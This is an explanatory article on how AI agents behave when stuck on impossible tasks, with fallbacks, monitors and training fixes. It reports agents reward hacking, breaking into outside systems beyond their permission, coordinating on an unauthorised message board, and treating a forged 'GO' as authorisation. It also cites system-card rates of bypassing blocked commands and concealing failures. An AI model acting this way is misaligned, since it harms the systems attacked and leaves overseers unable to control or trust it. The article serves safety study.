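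The incident resembles Minsky's story in that the agents in 66 of the 100 cases also showed a broader interest in shared equipment or login details. OpenAI reports that some stopped thinking about their own task and pursued whatever might be useful to the group. But unlike an agent that cares only about its goal, some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, so that others could learn from the result. Most had also given up on solving the original problem and were trying to get credit for it anyway, rather than seeking more computing power to solve it.

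### Why did the agents carry on?

OpenAI names four kinds of behaviour that contributed: reward hacking, persisting at tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorisation, and adopting other agents' goals. It also says the tasks had no "safe exit". These explanations can all be true, but the evidence for them differs.

Agents may learn reward hacking from broken tasks in training. Suppose a task has no proper solution, and the agent gets 1 point if it appears to succeed and nothing otherwise. An honest report of failure earns nothing, while a forbidden workaround that appears to succeed once in 20 attempts earns 0.05 points on average, so training will favour the workaround.

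OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes real cases of this. In one, the agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent took control of the computer running its browser, changed the time and received a reward. Such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model. Parts of that training also took place while agents had access to the internet and an earlier unauthorised message board, so the model already had practice with this kind of behaviour.

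That board had begun with impossible tasks. On May 8, an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using documents on the internet, which it couldn't reach. OpenAI hadn't meant to make the task impossible. The agent spent a long time looking for a way around the restriction. Four days later, another agent was missing a file it needed and left a note asking whether any other agent had it.

This history makes it very plausible that the behaviour is a learned habit. But OpenAI hasn't compared the model with one that had the same training without the broken tasks, so nobody can say how much of the behaviour came from those tasks.

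Persistence explains why the agents continued, but not why they turned to forbidden methods. An agent could use the same number of tokens looking for an honest solution, as Qwen apparently did in the 13 runs that reached Matter's step limit. Developers want persistence because it lets agents finish long tasks, but it becomes dangerous when an agent has run out of permitted methods and has learned forbidden ones.

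Experiments suggest that the agents' instructions and surroundings mattered. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked systems outside its task during ExploitGym. The rate could fall by more than 99% when the model ran with the instructions and harness from OpenAI's public products, so training hadn't made the attacks inevitable. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and they changed several things at once, so they don't show whether giving the model a way to stop would have been enough on its own.

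ImpossibleBench and Matter's experiments suggest that an exit would have helped if clear rules had come with it. The agents' behaviour suggests that an exit alone would not have done much. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six in which an agent considered alerting a human to what other agents were doing, but none did. Some remarked that they had nobody to tell, but they didn't look for a way to report it. Matter's agents had a reporting tool and ignored it until they were given a rule about what to report.

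Influence between agents helps explain how the incident spread, but not how it began, because the first agents had to break the rules before there was a board to join. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours, more than 90% joined the attack. One reasoned that the attack was outside its intended scope, but concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset.

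In Zhang's experiment, by contrast, reports of another agent's cheating had no effect. The difference may be that Zhang's agents read only a sentence or two about one other agent, while the agents on the board encountered hundreds that offered tools, gave orders and asked for help. The orders may have mattered more than the example other agents set. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and went ahead. Forged permission was also the only message that led any of Zhang's agents to change the tests.

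## What should an agent do when it reaches its limit?

A hard limit guarantees that an agent stops, but it may stop at a bad moment, such as after cancelling a customer's old contract and before setting up the new one. Designers therefore have to decide in advance what happens next. The harness often has to carry out that decision, because the model may have failed.

| Fallback | Safe when | Goes wrong when |
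|---|---|---|
| Return the best answer so far | A rough answer is useful and the user knows it is rough | The user takes it for a finished answer |
| Report the partial work and the obstacle | The agent has left nothing half-changed | Nobody reads the report in time |
| Ask a person | Waiting does no harm and someone is available | Many agents ask at once |
| Undo unfinished changes | Every change has a reliable reverse | Other people or programs have already acted on the changes |
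| Hand over to a simpler controller | The simpler controller can cope with the situation | It has the same fault, or stopping is dangerous |

Most of these take some work, so an agent needs a reserve. With a limit of 40 steps, for example, the harness could prompt the agent to wrap up after 35, leaving five to finish or undo the current change and write a report.

### An interrupted database move

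Suppose an agent has to move 10,000 customer records from an old database to a new one. It copies each record to the new database and then deletes the original. The harness stops it after it has copied record 6,000 but before it deletes the original. Record 6,000 is now in both databases, and records 6,001 to 10,000 are only in the old one. A billing program that reads both databases will charge one customer twice, and one that reads only the new database will miss 4,000 customers. If the agent had deleted each record before copying it, it could have lost record 6,000.

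A checkpoint is a saved note of finished work, such as "records 1 to 5,999 moved", that lets another agent continue without having to work out what happened. But an agent can always be interrupted between doing something and noting it. If the first agent copies record 6,000 and stops before updating the checkpoint, the second agent will copy that record again.

Copying a record again is harmless if the operation is repeatable, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. "Make the row for customer 6,000 match this record" is repeatable, but "Add a row for this customer" is not, because it creates a second row. If someone has corrected the new record in the meantime, even a repeatable operation would bring back the old details, so the agent should first check which version is newer.

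A transaction is a group of changes that a database makes either completely or not at all. If the program stops before it gives the final command, the database discards the whole group. Within one database, the agent could copy each record and delete the original in the same transaction, so no interruption could leave a record in two places.

An ordinary transaction covers only one database, so a change to two needs a coordinating program. The coordinator first has both databases prepare the change and guarantee that they can complete it, then instructs both to go ahead. If it stops between the two steps, both databases keep the record locked until they receive its decision, so this protection can itself cause a stall. The coordinator should be a program that saves its decisions and can restart on its own, rather than the agent.

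A different plan avoids most of these problems. The agent copies all the records and deletes nothing. A program then checks the copies. The company switches its other software to the new database in one step and deletes the old records later. If the agent reaches its limit before the switch, the old database is still complete and in use. However, the company has to block changes during the copying or recopy any records that change.

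Undoing the original move would be much harder. The agent would have to move 5,999 records back, which would take about as much work as it had already done and could be interrupted in the same way. Some actions can't be undone. If the agent has emailed customers about the move, it can only send a correction.

A stuck agent can also do damage while trying to clean up. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model whose commands all hung because of stuck search processes. The model then tried to kill every process it had permission to kill on that machine, but the command timed out before it took effect.

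### Watchdogs and circuit breakers

A watchdog timer restarts a computer unless its program resets the timer at regular intervals. Engineers use watchdogs in machines that are hard to reach, such as spacecraft. The timer catches a program that has frozen, but not one stuck in a loop that includes the reset. An agent's harness should therefore reset its watchdog only when the agent makes progress, not whenever it does something. The harness should also limit the number of restarts, because a fault that persists after one restart will trigger another restart.

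A circuit breaker blocks calls to a service that keeps failing. After five failures in a row, for example, it might reject every call for a minute and then let one through as a test. If the test succeeds, the breaker allows calls again, and otherwise the block lasts another minute. If agents make four calls a second to a broken service, this breaker would let through only about 65 calls in an hour instead of 14,400. The agents also find out at once that the service is unavailable, so they can report the problem or do other work. The breaker should count only failures of the service itself, or one agent's badly written requests could block the other agents.

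Restarting and blocking calls are poor remedies for a car in traffic, so engineers who design self-driving cars plan for a "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the car can't or shouldn't continue its trip. A simpler backup controller may be able to stop the car even if the main planning system has failed. The car is much safer stopped at the side of the road than in the middle of a junction.

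### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

Stopping can itself do harm. On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of junctions, and other drivers had to swerve around them (Fortune, 2025).

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for confirmation before they proceed. A power cut caused a sudden rise in these requests on a day when the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights. The backlog delayed some responses and added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service and told the cars to pull over and park, so that they could return to their depots in groups.

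Even a support team with ample capacity on an ordinary day can quickly fall behind when many requests for help have the same cause. Suppose a company's staff can answer 20 requests a minute from its cars and normally receive 15. If a power cut raises the number to 50, the backlog grows by 30 a minute. After ten minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another 15 minutes for an answer.

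Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, noted that some of the stopped taxis were also blocking other driverless taxis. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately.

Waymo said its confirmation requests were a precaution from its early days that it was adapting to a larger fleet. It planned to give cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce requests after another power cut, but other emergencies could still produce a backlog. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that the cars would respond properly to an earthquake.

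An agent that asks for help needs a plan for when no one answers. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, Astra can ask a question in the coding tool Codex and keep doing work that doesn't depend on the answer. If no answer comes, it makes reasonable assumptions about minor matters but waits before consequential decisions. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports simulated hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Astra often asked for permission but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some cases, its reasoning identified the messages as automated. A harness can prevent this by blocking the action until a person approves it.

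### Rewarding a model for giving up

The training that teaches many models to reason gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Admitting defeat therefore earns nothing, while a guess might be right. *Knowing When to Quit* (Guan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) instead gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer.

If the model's answer has probability *p* of being correct, submitting it earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points on average. The model should answer if *p* is above one half and refuse otherwise. If a wrong answer loses *c* points instead of one, the threshold is *c*/(1 + *c*), so a penalty of 9 would require 90% confidence. Designers can choose the penalty to match the harm a wrong answer would do.

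The reward has no effect if the model never refuses. Guan and colleagues tested five models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Without special instructions, the models almost never gave up. DeepSeek-R1 once claimed that an expression equalled the target of 0.3 when its value was 0.6.

Guan and colleagues solved this problem by turning failures into examples of refusal. They removed the wrong final answer from a failed attempt, added an apology, and had the model summarise how far it had got. They scored the edited version 0 and the original −1, so the model could learn from the difference.

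They measured what share of a model's unsuccessful responses were wrong answers rather than refusals. Training reduced this share from 65.5% to 7.0% for a model with 8 billion parameters and from 78.6% to 1.0% for one with 14 billion. The researchers also report no loss of performance on Countdown or on Sudoku puzzles, which weren't part of the training, so the models weren't refusing everything.

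Instructions alone worked less well. When the researchers told Qwen3-32B to admit when it couldn't solve a problem, it refused fewer than 30% of the hardest problems that were beyond it. It also gave up on as many as 10% of the problems it could usually solve.

Developers can also reward the report separately from the work. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* describes how OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to follow its answer with a "confession" that listed the instructions it should have followed and how well it had followed them. The reward for the confession depended on how complete and accurate it was. One test required a program that ran in essentially no time, which is impossible. Users can learn about a failure or a forbidden shortcut from a good confession, but it comes too late to prevent one.

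To decide whether to continue, an agent needs to estimate its chance of success before it finishes. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained agents to state their confidence at every step and scored each statement against the eventual result. If the score is the squared error, for example, a stated confidence of 90% gives an error of 0.81 when the attempt fails, and a confidence of 20% gives 0.04. The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it had more difficulty telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. An agent like this may be better at deciding whether to start a task than when to abandon an attempt.

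### Exits and impossible training tasks

An agent also needs an action that ends the run. The ImpossibleBench and missing-package experiments suggest that this action works best with clear rules for when to use it. Training should reward a correct report made through this action more than a forbidden workaround.

Taking impossible tasks out of training would remove one source of bad habits, but developers can't find them all. OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks, but says unstable infrastructure and subtle set-up errors make this difficult at the scale of its training. If one task in 1,000 were faulty, a set of a million would include 1,000 that could teach bad habits.

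Removing every impossible task could also leave a model without practice in reporting one. It is better to remove or repair tasks that are impossible by accident and include others that developers know are impossible. *HERA* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) generates such tasks automatically by changing the environment of a solvable task so that the task no longer has a valid solution. Because the original task remains available, developers can also check that the agent still completes it.

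### What OpenAI changed after the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 includes a plan for preventing similar incidents. The part on training includes three changes that are relevant to agents that get stuck:

- Training models to be more honest about their actions, abilities, uncertainty and possible failures.
- Using additional reward models, which score behaviour during training, to discourage unsafe conduct and the exploitation of weak graders.
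- Setting thresholds for bad behaviour at which staff must contain a training run, correct it while it continues, or fix the problem before the next run.

The plan also extends automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. Severe alerts go to staff at any hour, who should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a system that, like a watchdog timer, ends an evaluation if staff don't respond. According to OpenAI, the new monitoring would have triggered an alert more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

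The plan does not give agents an explicit exit action or commit to removing impossible tasks from training, though the honesty training could encourage agents to report failure.

The September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. In one test, the models attempted the hardest ExploitGym tasks or impossible ones while a second flag was available in a nearby service they had no permission to attack.

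| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attacked the forbidden service in the ExploitGym test | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a warning or an access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Retried or tried to bypass a command that a safety reviewer had blocked | 5% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |

In another test, the models had to do a task without the search tool it normally requires. Sol failed to mention the missing tool about ten times as often as Astra.

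These are large improvements, but the two models differ in many ways, so the results don't show which changes caused them. Astra legitimately solved 1.3% of the tasks in the ExploitGym test. The published results don't show whether it gave up and reported the obstacle in the other runs or kept working until it ran out of budget. During this test, its reasoning often mentioned the possibility that the task was intentionally impossible, so it may have behaved better because it suspected it was being tested.

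AISI's results were less favourable. In its simulated hacking tasks, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in two of 500 when the instructions explicitly ruled it out. These results are also hard to interpret because Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, but they suggest that clear rules still matter for a model with better training.

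### Giving up too soon

An agent that gives up easily is safe but not very useful. In OpenAI's account of long-running models, its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction. A more persistent model looked for ways around restrictions, and once spent an hour finding a weakness that let it post its results on a public website. But the same model had also disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing mathematical problem.

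An early stop can be hard to interpret. When reasoning models such as o3 stopped early on Apple's hardest puzzles, Apple's researchers regarded this as a failure. According to The Decoder, a Spanish team saw it as a learned strategy for recognising a dead end.

Rewards can teach a model to give up on problems that it could learn to solve. Suppose it answers one kind of problem correctly 30% of the time and can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Under the scoring rule used by Guan and colleagues, answering scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, so the model learns to refuse. It then gets few successes to learn from. If refusing scored half a point, the model would score higher on average by refusing any problem it had less than a 75% chance of solving.

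This matters less if the agent can check its work. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, five attempts have an 83% chance of producing at least one correct solution. When a reliable test can identify a correct solution, the agent should make the attempts and report failure only if none passes. Training should therefore penalise false claims of success but not honest attempts that fail.

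*StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested a separate monitor for deciding when an agent should give up. The monitor uses small language models trained on coding runs with known results. After five steps, and then every third step, it reads the last three actions and their results and stops the run if the estimated risk of failure is above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that the monitor would stop at most 5% of the successful runs in a separate sample.

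| Tasks | Agent | Successful runs kept | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.0% | −4.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | +0.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | GPT-5.6 Luna | 72.2% | −24.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | −30.6% |

In the third row, the monitor lowered the cost per solved task, but the agent solved far fewer tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 144 of the 213 SWE-bench Pro tasks without the monitor and 104 with it, while the total cost fell by about 45%. The savings for each of the 40 lost solutions were about 1.6 times the original average cost of a solution. If a solved task is worth more than that to the developer, letting every run finish is better. The monitor also stopped 27.8% of the runs in this group that would otherwise have succeeded, far above the target of 5%, so a threshold that works for one set of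 tasks may not suit another.

A more capable monitor may not be worth its cost. Claude Opus 5 was better at predicting which Claude Sonnet 4.6 runs would fail on SWE-bench Verified, but its fees raised the cost per solved task by 34.7%.

Pausing a run is less risky than ending it, because a mistaken pause delays a solution rather than losing it, provided the user responds. OpenAI's monitor for long-running models can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

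An agent can get better at stopping on infeasible tasks without completing fewer feasible ones. Luo and colleagues repeatedly adapted an agent's harness to its earlier failures and generated new tasks aimed at its weaknesses. On new tasks, the agent correctly stopped on 83.3% of infeasible tasks, up from 61.7%, and completed 76.7% of feasible ones, up from 68.3%.
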